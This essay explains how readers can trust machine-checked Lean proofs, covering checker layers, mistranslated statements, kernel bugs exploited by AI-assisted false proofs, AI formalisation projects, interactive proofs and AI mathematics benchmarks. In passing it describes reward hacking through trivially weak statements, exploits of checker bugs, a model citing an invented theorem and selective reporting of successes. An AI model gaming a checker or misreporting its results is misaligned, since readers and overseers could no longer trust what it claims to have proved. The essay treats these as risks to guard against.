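Lean's reference manual recommends a series of increasingly strict checks, depending on how much the reader trusts the sender. It puts AI-written proofs that nobody has reviewed in the same category as proofs from someone who is trying to cheat.

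In everyday use, two blue ticks next to a theorem show that the kernel has accepted its proof. But the proof may depend on another theorem whose author wrote "sorry", a placeholder that Lean accepts for the time being in place of a proof. The reader can find this out by asking Lean to list every axiom that the theorem depends on, because each "sorry" counts as an axiom. Ordinary mathematics in Lean needs at most three:

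- Two statements that imply each other are equal.
- One can pick an element from any collection that is not empty.
- When a relation sorts objects into classes, related objects belong to the same class, as 1/2 and 2/4 are the same fraction.

If the list contains anything else, the theorem is only as reliable as the extra axiom.

A Lean file is also a program, and a tactic can do anything a program can, including adding a theorem to Lean's records without sending it to the kernel. The tool lean4checker guards against this by running all the stored proofs through the kernel. It doesn't help if the sender's code has already taken over the reader's computer.

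The strictest check uses a tool called comparator. The reader writes the theorem's statement in a separate file. Comparator processes the sender's files in a sandbox, which isolates them from the rest of the computer, and exports the proof as plain data. Outside the sandbox, it confirms that the sender proved the reader's statement and checks the proof with the kernel. It can also use nanoda, a second checker that Chris Bailey wrote independently in another programming language. Lean's instructions for comparator warn readers not to compile the sender's files beforehand, because the code in them could change the reader's own statement.

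| Check | What it rules out | What the reader still trusts |
|---|---|---|
| Blue ticks | An incomplete or incorrect proof of this theorem | Everything the theorem depends on |
| List of axioms | Missing proofs further back, and extra axioms | That the sender's code is honest |
| lean4checker | Theorems that bypassed the kernel | That the code hasn't corrupted the stored files or the computer |
| Comparator with nanoda | Malicious code, a changed statement, and a bug in only one checker | The sandbox, comparator itself, Lean's logic, and that the checkers don't fail on the same proof |

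In every row, the reader also trusts that the formal statement means what it appears to mean.

### The logic, the compiler and the hardware

Lean's logic could in principle be inconsistent, and then even a perfect kernel would accept a proof of any statement. *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024) cites a proof that Lean is consistent if set theory with added axioms for certain very large sets is consistent. Most mathematicians are confident that this set theory is consistent, but by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency. The reader therefore has to accept some set of axioms without further proof.

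The kernel is a program, so it also depends on the compiler that turned it into machine instructions and on the code that reads files and manages memory. This code can have bugs even when the mathematics is right. *Who watches the watchers* (2026) describes a bug in Lean's supporting code that a five-line program could trigger by trying to read an impossibly large number of bytes. Lean reserved too little memory and then wrote past the end of it.

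Random hardware faults are easier to deal with than bugs in the checking program, because the reader can repeat the check on a second computer. If faults made each computer accept a bad proof once in a billion runs, and the faults were independent, both would accept it only once in 10¹⁸ pairs of runs. Repeating the check doesn't help with a bug, which will cause the same mistake every time. To catch that mistake, the reader needs a checker that someone else has written separately.

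### A correct proof of the wrong statement

None of this protects a reader from misunderstanding the theorem. Naskręcki's lecture *Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean* (2026) distinguishes translating a statement into Lean from finding a proof of it. A proof checker can't guarantee that the translated statement matches what the mathematician meant.

For example, twin primes are primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13, and the twin prime conjecture says that there are infinitely many such pairs. Mathematicians have worked on it since the nineteenth century. Someone might put it into Lean like this, with p, q and N standing for whole numbers from 0 upwards:

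- Definition: p and q are *close* if p ≠ q and p − q ≤ 2.
- Theorem: for every N, there are two close primes p and q, both greater than N.

This looks right. Two different primes greater than 2 can't differ by 1, because one of them would be even, so if they are at most 2 apart they must be twins.

But in Lean, if subtracting one of these whole numbers from another would give a negative answer, the result is 0. This convention is deliberate and saves authors from having to prove that p is at least q whenever they write p − q. So 11 − 101 = 0, which is less than 2, and 11 and 101 count as close.

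The theorem is now easy to prove. Euclid showed there is always a larger prime, so we can take any prime p greater than N and then any prime q greater than p. Then p − q = 0, which completes the proof. Lean shows its blue ticks, the list of axioms contains nothing unusual, and nanoda accepts the proof too. Comparator would also accept it if the reader had made the same mistake in the trusted file.

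The definition can be corrected by replacing p − q ≤ 2 with q = p + 2, which avoids subtraction.

A wrong definition is dangerous when it makes a statement weaker, because a proof may then be easier to find. Reinforcement learning could make this worse if a system writes its own statements and earns a reward for every proof the checker accepts, since trivial theorems would earn rewards too. If the mistake instead makes the statement false, nobody can prove it unless the checker has a bug. If it makes the statement stronger, a proof gives the reader more than expected.

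AlphaProof trained partly on problems that software had translated into Lean. According to an essay in Asterisk, its proofs weren't always of the statements people had intended. A correct proof of a different statement was still useful for training, because it was an example of correct reasoning, but it wouldn't help someone who wanted an answer to the original question.

### How readers guard against this

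The best protection is for someone other than the sender to write the statement before the proof exists. This is why comparator requires a separate file for the statement. The sender then can't choose a convenient definition, but the person who writes the statement can still make a mistake.

Readers can also test a definition by proving small facts about it, but good tests have to include cases the definition should exclude. The definition of "close" passes the obvious tests, since 11 and 13 are close in either order, as they should be. The mistake appears only when someone tries to prove that 11 and 101 are not close, or that the order doesn't matter. In Lean, one can prove that 11 and 101 are close, but that 101 and 11 aren't, since 101 − 11 = 90.

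Definitions from a standard library such as Mathlib have been through many such tests, since hundreds of later theorems may depend on them. A wrong definition of "prime" would soon make it impossible to prove a well-known fact about primes. A definition that the sender made up for one theorem has not been tested in this way.

Another method is to translate the formal statement back into English and compare it with the original. Asterisk reports that Christian Szegedy, then at Google, proposed this in 2020 as a way to train translation software. The comparison would catch many mistakes, but software that fails to account for Lean's subtraction rule when translating into Lean may also fail to do so when translating back.

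The reader also has to check that the symbols have their usual meanings, because a Lean file can introduce its own notation. For example, a sender could redefine "+" and leave the statement looking normal. Lean's manual recommends checking every definition the statement refers to, and says that some external checkers can print the statement without the sender's notation.

### False proofs that passed

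In July 2026, several people found serious bugs in the kernel itself. Lean's 2026 release notes credit Patrick Hulin, who was using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, with finding a bug that let malicious code make the kernel accept any theorem. The code had to run in the same process as the kernel, so anyone using comparator was safe.

Three days after the fix came out, Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture that he had produced with AI help. The conjecture says that every positive whole number eventually leads to 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add 1 when it is odd. Starting from 6, for example, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. Lean and a week-old version of nanoda both accepted Kumar's disproof.

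skybrian, in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, quotes an account of what had gone wrong by Leonardo de Moura, Lean's creator. Lean lets authors define new kinds of objects, and these definitions can have parameters that they never use. In one complicated type of definition, the kernel dropped the unused parameters without checking them, so a proof could hide a meaningless expression there. The old nanoda did check that place, but it had an unrelated bug of its own and accepted the particular expression that Kumar's proof had put there.

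Kiran Gopinathan reduced the false proof to a short example and reported it on 28 July. Lean's developers proposed a fix an hour later. The nanoda bug had been fixed the week before, after Jeremy Chen reported it. Kumar thought the timing was a coincidence, but couldn't rule out that the AI model had read Chen's report.

A second checker protects better against honest mistakes than against someone looking for bugs. A sender who knows a bug in each of two checkers can design a single proof that exploits both, even if each checker misses only one bad proof in a thousand and one might expect both to miss only one in a million. Lean's developers therefore advise readers in their release notes to update both programs. The checkers also have to be designed independently. Carneiro's checker, Lean4Lean, had the same bug as the kernel because he had copied that part of its design.

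*Why is it all in the kernel?*, a Machine Logic blog post about the Collatz case, points out that people have found bugs like Lean's in Isabelle and many other proof checkers.

In September 2026, the security company Trail of Bits found a loophole outside the kernel. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows a very short file that Lean marked with blue ticks. Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy

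aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ

when n is greater than 2. The file contained no number theory. It used an option to run long calculations as compiled code and trust the answers, which is much faster than having the kernel do them.

The compiled code for a Lean function that extracts part of a string did not match the function's logical definition. When asked for one byte from a position far past the end of the string, the definition gave an empty string, but the compiled code returned the whole original string. Lean could therefore prove that the same string was both empty and not empty. Any statement follows from such a contradiction. If P is true, then "P or Fermat's Last Theorem" is true, and if P is also false, Fermat's Last Theorem must be true.

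The list of axioms revealed the trick, because Lean records each answer it takes from compiled code as an extra axiom. A reader who looked only at the blue ticks would have been fooled. Lean's developers fixed part of the problem within about three hours and the rest within five days.

In late November 2026, Lean's Kernel Arena, a public test of proof checkers, listed 36 entries, including versions in COBOL and Fortran. The official kernel and nanoda each rejected all 97 invalid proofs in the test, but some of the newer checkers accepted a few. Passing the test doesn't rule out a bug that nobody has thought to test for. Carneiro hopes to go further by proving a checker correct, and wrote Lean4Lean in Lean itself so that its correctness could be stated and proved there. Carneiro has completed part of this work.

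### Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days

Before computers could check proofs of this size, experts spent months checking the first real proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem* recounts that Andrew Wiles presented it in June 1993, and that a reviewer's question exposed a serious gap two months later. Wiles spent a year repairing it, partly with his former student Richard Taylor. The published proof was 129 pages long.

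In August 2026, dozens of agents running an internal Claude model wrote a complete Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. They followed a simplified form of Wiles's argument, so the mathematics was mostly known. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, people wrote the one-line statement of the theorem and occasionally suggested priorities, but wrote none of the proof. The proof contains 29,511 theorems in about 13 million lines of code, more than five times as much code as Mathlib.

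The agents worked on a platform that checked each theorem separately, assuming that the theorems it relied on were true. This is efficient, but it can miss circular reasoning. If one agent proved A from B and another proved B from A, both proofs would pass, but neither theorem would have any support. The platform guarded against this by keeping a map of the dependencies between theorems, in which no theorem could depend on itself, even indirectly. It marked a theorem as proved only once every theorem beneath it on the map had a proof. When it marked the last theorem as proved, one agent told the team that it would be wrong to call the theorem formalised until someone had rechecked the whole proof, including the map.

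The team first recompiled every proof outside the platform, then combined them into a single project that could be built only if the final theorem depended on no axioms beyond Lean's three standard ones. They also used the project to derive Mathlib's own version of Fermat's Last Theorem. Comparator confirmed the statement, and both the kernel and nanoda accepted the proof, though the team had modified nanoda slightly to make it faster. Building the project from scratch takes almost six hours on 96 processor cores, or about 560 core-hours, a small fraction of the time it took to check the 200-terabyte proof about Pythagorean triples.

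Fermat's Last Theorem is especially well suited to this kind of checking. Its statement uses only whole numbers, addition and powers, which leaves little room for a misleading definition. The proof uses much harder concepts, such as modular forms, but a reader doesn't have to check how the agents defined them, because even if one of those definitions was unusual, the proof still had to end with the ordinary statement about aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ.

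This protection covers only the final theorem. To reach it, the agents proved several famous results, including theorems by Barry Mazur and Kenneth Ribet, but only in the special cases they needed. The project's documentation warns readers not to cite these as the general theorems. Anyone who wanted to use one would have to read its statement and definitions carefully.

During the work, one agent approved a false lemma after arguing that a certain case was fine. Another agent then calculated that case and found a counterexample. Such a mistake could have wasted a lot of time, but it couldn't have made the final theorem false, because the lemma had no valid proof for the kernel to accept.

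Kevin Buzzard, who leads a project at Imperial College London to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem, reviewed the result. He told Anthropic that it relied on no assumptions beyond the axioms of mathematics. But The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that he thought it contained nothing new about mathematics, and that its value was in showing how much existing mathematics can now be formalised by software.

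### Finite simple groups and VP ≠ VNP

The classification of finite simple groups is much harder to check. All finite groups are built from these groups, much as whole numbers are built from primes. The theorem lists them all: several infinite families and 26 exceptions, called *sporadic* groups. Scientific American (2015) puts the original proof at 10,000 to 15,000 pages, in hundreds of articles by more than 100 authors.

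In October 2026, the company Axiom Math announced a complete Lean proof that its staff and dozens of AI agents had produced in 24 days. The work exposed errors, most of them minor, in the published arguments. An error in a proof doesn't make its theorem false, and this theorem held. But readers had relied on those arguments for decades without noticing the errors, so they had trusted the authors and journals somewhat too much on the details.

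Someone relying on the Lean proof doesn't have to read thousands of pages, but does have to check the list. *Formal Abstract of the CFSG* (van Doorn, 2019) describes an earlier project that wrote the statement in Lean without proving it. The project defined most of the sporadic groups by *presentations*, which give a few basic elements and the equations they satisfy. One wrong symbol in an equation could define a different group.

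If the mistake left a sporadic group off the list, the theorem would be false, and a correct checker could not have accepted a proof of it. If the mistake added something to the list, the theorem would still be true but weaker. A list that ended with "or any other finite simple group" would even make it trivial. A useful test is therefore to prove the converse, that every group on the list is finite and simple.

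The statement VP ≠ VNP falls between these two cases. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported that Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of it in November 2026, both with Lean versions. The statement concerns the *permanent* of a square table of numbers. For a table with a and b in the top row and c and d in the bottom row, the permanent is ad + bc, while the determinant is ad − bc. For larger tables, both are sums of a huge number of products. There is a fast way to calculate the determinant, but the new proofs show that calculating the permanent using only addition and multiplication takes a number of operations that grows faster than any fixed power of the table's size.

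A reader who wants to know what Lean has checked needs to understand a few definitions:

- the permanent
- a *circuit*, meaning a sequence of additions and multiplications that starts from the numbers in the table and any fixed numbers
- the size of a circuit, meaning how many operations it uses
- what it means for the size to grow no faster than a fixed power

Small mistakes here could make the theorem trivial. If the definition of a circuit left out multiplication, no circuit could calculate even ad + bc. If the theorem said only that no *single* circuit works for tables of every size, it would be obvious, because each circuit has a fixed number of inputs. The correct version allows a different circuit for each size and limits how quickly the circuits grow.

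Proving in Lean that the two companies' statements imply each other would not help compare them, because any two proved statements imply each other, however different their subjects. A better test is to compare the definitions, for example by proving that both versions of "circuit" can calculate the same things with about the same number of operations.

### What the reader has to know

Checking the derivation takes no knowledge of the physical world, because the kernel only compares and calculates with symbols. A reader who worries about faulty chips needs some knowledge of machines, but the checking procedure doesn't require it.

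Confirming that the formal statement matches the intended one takes social knowledge. Lean's axioms don't determine what mathematicians mean by "twin primes" or "the permanent". People learn this from textbooks, papers and one another, and someone has to judge whether the formal version has the same meaning. Lean can prove that two definitions are equivalent, but a person still has to decide that at least one of them is right.

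The sender doesn't always need this knowledge. If the reader supplies the formal statement, as Anthropic's team did for Fermat's Last Theorem, a system could prove it without knowing that anyone had ever cared about it. A system that proposes its own theorem and definitions gives the reader more to check. It also needs to know something about its readers so that they can recognise what it has proved.

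## Testing a mathematician through messages alone

A reader who has checked a complete Lean file knows that the theorem is true, but may know nothing about the sender. Anyone deciding whether to offer the sender a job, or another problem, has to judge the sender as well. Mathematicians judged their correspondents by post long before computers existed.

### Ramanujan's letter and an anonymous post

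In January 1913, the Cambridge mathematician G. H. Hardy received a letter from Srinivasa Ramanujan, a clerk in Madras with no degree. It stated about a hundred results, mostly without proofs. One of them was

1 / (1 + e^(−2π) / (1 + e^(−4π) / (1 + …))) = [√((5 + √5)/2) − (1 + √5)/2] × e^(2π/5)

In the fraction on the left, each denominator contains another fraction, without end. Hardy could not prove this formula. A calculator gives 0.998136 for both sides, so the formula is very unlikely to be a random guess, though this does not prove it.

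Hardy later described his reasoning. He recognised some of the formulas as known, and he proved others, though with more trouble than he expected. He could not prove the strangest ones, including the formula above, but he thought they had to be true because nobody would have had the imagination to invent them. He also considered whether the writer was a fraud, but a fraud would have needed incredible skill to write such a letter, and Hardy thought that great mathematicians were more common than frauds that skilled.

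Hardy was looking for the best explanation of the whole letter, so he could tolerate some mistakes. Ramanujan wrongly claimed, for example, to have a formula for the number of primes below a given number, with an error that stayed small however large the number was. Hardy wrote back asking for proofs, and Ramanujan came to Cambridge in 1914.

This way of judging depends on social knowledge, such as what other people have published and how common skilled frauds are. It would work less well for a letter from a machine, because machines can now easily produce convincing nonsense. *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* (Howlett, 2026) quotes the mathematician Daniel Litt on a test in which AI models solved perhaps eight research problems but also produced "thousands and thousands of pages of garbage".

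In 2011, someone posted a proof anonymously on 4chan, an online message board better known for jokes and insults. Fans of a Japanese cartoon series wanted to watch its 14 episodes in every possible order, and asked how short the viewing list could be if the orders were allowed to overlap. With three episodes, the list 123121321 contains all six orders: 123, 231, 312, 213, 132 and 321. Mathematicians call such a list a *superpermutation*. The post proved that for n episodes the list must have a length of at least

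n! + (n − 1)! + (n − 2)! + n − 3

where n! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n. For n = 3 this gives 6 + 2 + 1 + 0 = 9, exactly the length of the list above. For 14 episodes it gives 93,884,313,611.

The proof counts wasted episodes. The first order takes n episodes, and each later episode completes at most one new order, so the list has at least n + n! − 1 episodes, which is 8 for n = 3. But after 12312, which contains 123, 231 and 312, the next episode is always wasted, because episode 3 repeats the order 123 and episodes 1 and 2 don't complete any order. In general, the orders fall into (n − 1)! groups like this one, and finishing any group except the last wastes at least one episode. A similar argument about larger groups adds another (n − 2)! − 1, which gives the formula.

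Few mathematicians noticed the post until 2018, when the science fiction writer Greg Egan found a new way of making short lists and Robin Houston drew attention to the old proof. Houston, Jay Pantone and Vince Vatter checked the argument and wrote it up as a paper, with "Anonymous 4chan Poster" as the first author. Computer searches are consistent with the result. The shortest list for four episodes has length 33, equal to the bound, and the shortest for five has length 153, one more than the bound.

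Hardy believed in Ramanujan's ability before anyone had proved many of the formulas, while readers of the 4chan post believed the theorem and still know nothing about its author.

### Right and wrong answers

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) proposed a test in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. In a sample exchange, the interrogator asks for the sum of 34,957 and 70,764. The answer after about 30 seconds is 105,621, but the correct sum is 105,721. Someone who forgot to carry a 1 into the hundreds column would make this mistake.

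Turing did not comment on the mistake there, but he noted that slow and inaccurate arithmetic would immediately expose a person pretending to be a machine. Later in the paper, he suggested that a machine playing the game would make mistakes on purpose.

In a test by messages, a correct answer to a hard question is evidence that the sender can work it out, but a wrong answer may be deliberate. A sender could fake ignorance just as easily. If it said that it had never heard of water, no exchange of messages could confirm this. We can only find out whether a mathematician has managed without knowledge of the physical world if we know how it learned, as the researchers who built Minimo did.

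Turing chose typed messages partly so that a machine would not lose because it did not look human. The contestants could boast about their strength or charm, but the interrogator could not demand a practical demonstration. A contestant can, however, demonstrate mathematical ability in a typed message.

Suppose someone asks for the factors of 8,051. If the reply is 83 × 97, a single multiplication confirms it. Finding the factors takes more work. Someone who divides by each prime in turn will fail 22 times before reaching 83. A cleverer solver might notice that

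8,051 = 8,100 − 49 = 90² − 7² = (90 − 7)(90 + 7)

Someone can check a factorization without knowing how the sender found it. For large numbers, checking the factors is also much faster than finding them. A computer can multiply two 300-digit primes almost instantly, but no published method lets an ordinary computer recover them from the product in a reasonable time.

### Catching a false claim with random questions

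*A Survey of Interactive Verifiable Computing* (2025) compares this kind of checking to reading a proof in a book, where the reader can't ask the author anything. That is a problem if the only known proof is too long to send. For example, if someone claims to have summed a formula over 2³⁰⁰ cases, nobody could send or read all the values.

In an *interactive proof*, a *prover* tries to convince a *verifier* that a claim is true. The verifier has much less computing time but can ask random questions. Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff, and separately László Babai, introduced the idea in the 1980s. *Security, Fault Tolerance, and Communication Complexity in Distributed Systems* (2021) gives its two requirements. An honest prover must almost always convince the verifier when the claim is true, and no prover, however powerful or dishonest, can have more than a small chance of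 doing so when it is false.

The *sum-check protocol* shows how this can work. Take the formula

g(x, y) = x + xy + 2

and count only remainders after division by the prime 101. The prover claims that the values of g add up to 11 when x and y are each 0 or 1. The claim is true, since the four values are 2, 2, 3 and 4. The verifier could easily add these up, but the same method works when there are far too many cases to add.

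The prover starts by adding up the cases for y while leaving x open:

g(x, 0) + g(x, 1) = (x + 2) + (2x + 2) = 3x + 4

The prover sends this expression, and the verifier checks that its values at x = 0 and x = 1 add up to 11. The verifier then picks a random number for x, say 5, which gives 19. The prover must then show that g(5, 0) + g(5, 1) = 19, so it sends g(5, y) = 7 + 5y. The verifier checks this in the same way and picks a random number for y, say 3, which gives 22. Finally, the verifier calculates g(5, 3) itself and checks that it equals 22.

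| Step | True claim: the sum is 11 | False claim: the sum is 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Prover sends an expression in x | 3x + 4 | 4x + 4 |
| Verifier adds its values at 0 and 1 | 4 + 7 = 11 | 4 + 8 = 12 |
| Verifier picks x = 5 | 19 | 24 |
| Prover sends an expression in y | 7 + 5y | 7 + 10y |
| Verifier adds its values at 0 and 1 | 7 + 12 = 19 | 7 + 17 = 24 |
| Verifier picks y = 3 | 22 | 37 |
| Verifier calculates g(5, 3) | 22, so it accepts | 22, so it rejects |

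A prover that claims the sum is 12 can't send 3x + 4, because the verifier's first check would fail. It has to send a different straight line. Two different lines meet in at most one place, so at most one of the 101 numbers the verifier might pick would leave the false claim undetected. In the table that number is x = 0, where both lines give 4. The prover gets one more such chance in the second round, so its probability of avoiding detection is at most 2/101, or about 2%. Ten independent runs reduce this limit to about one in 10¹⁷.

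The prover must not be able to predict the questions. If it knew that the first number would be 5, it could cheat by sending 59x + 27. The values at 0 and 1 are 27 and 86, which add up to 113 and leave the required remainder of 12. The value at 5 is 322, which leaves 19, the true value. The prover could then answer honestly and pass every remaining check. But the verifier can announce each number publicly once the prover has sent its expression. *Formal Verification of the Sumcheck Protocol* (2024) calls such a protocol *public coin* and formalizes it in the proof checker Isabelle.

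With 300 variables, the verifier still needs only 300 questions and one value of g. One can write a statement of propositional logic as a formula of this kind, using multiplication for "and" and 1 − P for "not P". The sum can then count the cases in which the statement is false. With a 100-digit prime in place of 101, an ordinary computer could check a prover's claim that a statement with 300 variables is never false. The prover might still have to go through every case to find this out, so the method makes only the checking easier.

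Adi Shamir's theorem IP = PSPACE, which *State of the Art Report* (2023) dates to 1992, shows how far interactive proofs can go. PSPACE is the class of yes-or-no questions that a computer can answer with memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, however long the computation takes. IP is the class of questions for which a prover can demonstrate a "yes" answer by exchanging messages with a verifier whose time has the same kind of limit. Shamir proved that the two classes are the same. One question in PSPACE is whether the first player can force a win from a given position in the game Hex, on a board of any size. A prover that somehow knew the answer was yes could convince a much slower verifier without going through every possible game.

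The theory assumes the verifier never makes a mistake. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) studies what happens when the verifier is a person, who may get some checks wrong. The sum-check protocol requires no physical knowledge, but the verifier needs a source of numbers the prover can't predict.

### Showing that one has a proof without revealing it

A sender may want to show that it has a proof before handing it over, perhaps because it fears the reader will steal it. A *zero-knowledge proof* convinces the reader that a claim is true without revealing anything else.

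A well-known example uses a network of points, some of them joined by lines. The prover claims to have coloured every point red, green or blue so that no line joins two points of the same colour. In each round:

1. The prover swaps the three colours around at random, so that every red point might become blue, and locks each point's colour in a separate box.
2. The verifier chooses a line.
3. The prover opens the boxes at the two ends, and the verifier checks that the colours differ.

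If the prover has no valid colouring, at least one line will always join two points of the same colour. For example, four points that are all joined to one another have no valid colouring. This network has six lines, so a cheating prover escapes detection in each round with a probability of at most 5/6, and survives 100 rounds at most about once in 80 million attempts.

An honest prover gives away nothing, because each time the verifier sees only two different colours chosen at random, which it could have made up itself. When the two sides can only exchange messages, encryption replaces the boxes. The prover sends each colour in an encrypted form that it can unlock later but can't change.

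A colouring problem of this kind can express whether a theorem has a formal proof below a given length. In principle, a sender can therefore use this method to show that it has a proof of any theorem it has proved. The network would be enormous, so practical systems use other methods.

*zkPi* (Laufer, Ozdemir and Boneh, 2024) presented the first practical system for doing this with Lean proofs. The sender turns its proof into a tree of small inferences and produces one short message showing that every inference is valid. The reader needs only this message and the theorem. Given up to 4.5 minutes per theorem, the system succeeded for 57.9% of the theorems in Lean's standard library and 14.1% of those in Mathlib.

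The reader does learn one thing about the proof, namely which *inductive* definitions it uses. These definitions build objects step by step, as one can build the whole numbers from 0 by repeatedly adding 1. The guarantee is also weaker than the sum-check protocol's, because it holds only against senders with limited computing power.

In *microLean and macroLean*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) note that zkPi omits several important features of Lean. They avoided these omissions by running nanoda, the independent Lean checker, inside a system that can certify the result of any program. For the theorem n + 0 = 0 + n, Lean's ordinary check took 2.3 milliseconds, but producing the zero-knowledge certificate took 19 minutes. The certificate was 4 kilobytes long and took about a quarter of a second to check.

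Wang and colleagues also describe a case in which this kind of certificate failed. Google used one to show that it had a faster quantum algorithm for breaking elliptic-curve cryptography, without revealing the algorithm. Trail of Bits then found bugs in Google's code and used them to produce a valid certificate for an even faster algorithm that it did not have.

Developers can also train a model to justify its own answers. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) describes work by Noga Amit and colleagues on *self-proving models*, which must convince a fixed verifier that their answers are correct. For example, a model asked for the greatest common divisor of 212 and 159 could answer 53 and add that 212 − 159 = 53. The verifier checks the subtraction and confirms that 53 divides both numbers. Any number that divides both must also divide their difference, so no common divisor can be greater than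 53.

A model with a high average score can still get a particular answer wrong, so a self-proving model lets the user check each answer. A person first has to design the verifier that does the checking, so the method works only for questions whose answers someone already knows how to check.

### A true theorem and an able sender

None of these methods shows that the sender can do mathematics. A message from zkPi shows that the sender has a proof, but the sender may have copied it from a book. Interactive questions are harder to answer by copying, but the sender can pass them on to a hidden helper. In an old story, a beginner plays two chess masters by post, taking White against one and Black against the other, and copies each master's moves into the other game, so both masters think they are facing a strong player.

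Luck can also make a sender look able. Someone who guesses the answers to ten yes-or-no questions has a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting them all right, so if a thousand people guess, at least one may well pass. Nobody is likely to guess a long proof, but people can still mislead by showing only their successes.

In October 2026, OpenAI released hundreds of mathematical papers written by an AI model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the model had tried about 4,000 open problems and that the release covered 372 of them. OpenAI counted 63% of the 372 as fully solved, or about 6% of all the problems tried. Someone who saw only the published results would greatly overestimate the model's chance of solving the next problem, though the failures don't make the successful proofs any less valid.

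In this case outsiders at least knew how many problems the model had tried. Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the age of AI*, complains that people announce successes but not failures. They often don't disclose the number of attempts, the computing cost, the amount of human help, or how much of the solution was already in the literature. Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, call such announcements "a numerator without a denominator". They gave five AI systems the same 68 open problems, with a budget of $300 per problem and no human help, and the best system solved 3%. *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026) instead tests models on a random sample of conjectures.

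Telling mathematical skill from knowledge of a single result was a problem long before AI. In 1535, Antonio Maria Fior challenged Niccolò Tartaglia to a contest in which each man set the other 30 problems. Fior's teacher had told him a secret method for one type of cubic equation, and all of Fior's problems were of that type. Tartaglia discovered the method shortly before the deadline and solved them all. His own problems were more varied, and Fior could solve very few of them, which showed how little he could do beyond his one method.

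Examiners can make deception harder by using fresh problems, which leave nothing to copy, and by setting a time limit, which gives a hidden helper less time to work. Using many problems makes luck less important. Examiners can also seal their own answers before the test, which hides them from the contestants and shows that the examiners didn't change them afterwards.

### The first round of First Proof

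In February 2026, a group of 11 mathematicians tried several of these measures together. *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026) posed ten questions that had come up in their own research. They had solved each one in about five pages or less, but had not published the answers or given talks on them. They posted the answers in encrypted form and revealed them about a week later. In the meantime, anyone could try the questions with any AI system, including systems that could search the internet.

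Even these questions were not completely new. After the answers came out, Howlett (2026) reported in *First Proof is AI’s toughest math test yet. The results are mixed* that a nearly identical proof for the ninth problem already existed. An archived copy of one organiser's website also had a sketch of a proof for the first problem, though the models still couldn't fill in the gaps.

In the organisers' tests, the best public models solved two of the ten problems. Howlett reports that amateurs and professional mathematicians, using groups of models that checked one another's work, solved only one more. OpenAI's internal model appeared to solve five, and Google DeepMind's system Aletheia six, although experts disagreed about one of the six. OpenAI first thought six of its proofs were probably correct, but concedes in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that its proof for the second problem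 was wrong.

People also disagreed about how much human help the models had received. OpenAI acknowledged that its staff sometimes suggested that the model retry strategies that had looked promising. They also asked it to expand parts of some proofs after experts commented on them, and picked the best of a few attempts at some problems. Silicon Reckoner's *The Future of Math Research in the Age of AI* objected that such help was strictly against the rules. Google said that no person had intervened in Aletheia's work, but the organisers could not confirm this.

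The companies might have done better than the public because they had stronger models, better software around the models, or undisclosed human help. A reader with only the finished proofs could not tell which.

### Tighter controls

For the second round, in June 2026, the organisers ran every test themselves. According to *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026), each system received ten unpublished problems and had 24 hours to solve them, with no further interaction. Thirty experts graded the answers, which were labelled with animal names such as Ocelot and Badger so that the experts did not know which system had written each one. Each problem's contributor had described in writing beforehand how new and difficult the solution was, so the organisers could not decide afterwards that a solved problem had been easy.

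The test covered ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and three *harnesses*, programs from university teams that call public models many times and check their work. On seven of the ten problems, at least one of the four systems gave a passing answer. The best single system, ProofCouncil, passed six and produced nothing on another because of a technical fault.

The solution to the sixth problem is good evidence of real ability. The problem's two contributors had spent four to five months on the work behind it, but the harness from the University of California, Los Angeles, solved it within the 24 hours, and the referees found no mathematical errors. A hidden human helper would have had to be extraordinarily fast. On the fifth problem, ProofCouncil found a correct proof that took a different approach from the contributors' and proved a slightly stronger intermediate result.

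The second problem shows how hard it can be to separate copying from skill. Richard Schwartz, who contributed it, had solved a famous problem about paper Möbius bands, which are strips whose ends are joined after a half-twist. He changed the setting so that nobody could simply quote his theorem. Three systems solved the new problem by adapting his old proof, and two of them even reused his labels B, T, D and H without crediting the paper. Schwartz had predicted that a good graduate student who knew his earlier proof could solve the new problem fairly quickly, while someone who didn't might need years. So the systems had done some mathematics, but much less than a reader unfamiliar with Schwartz's paper might think.

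On the fourth problem, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro easily deduced the answer from a theorem it attributed to an earlier paper by Larry Guth, who contributed the problem. The paper contains no such theorem, and the invented one was essentially the statement the model was supposed to prove. Lean would not have accepted this argument, because it would have required a proof of the invented theorem too.

The organisers still lacked complete control. They ran the harnesses on rented computers, but the AI models ran on the companies' own machines, so the organisers could reach them only through messages. Abouzaid and colleagues call the systems' independence from human help "near-guaranteed". The organisers had also used preliminary tests to choose problems that couldn't be solved with standard methods, and none of the models in those tests solved any of the final ten. A system's score therefore doesn't show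 what share of ordinary research questions it could solve.

In the third round, in October 2026, incorrect answers could earn negative scores. According to *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026), correctness was scored from −1 to 1, and a solution needed at least 0.5 to pass. First Proof (2026) reports that ProofCouncil passed on nine of the ten problems and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, used directly, passed on seven. A system based on Kimi K3, a model anyone can download, passed on none. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) warns against combining these results with the second round's because both the problems and the scoring had changed.

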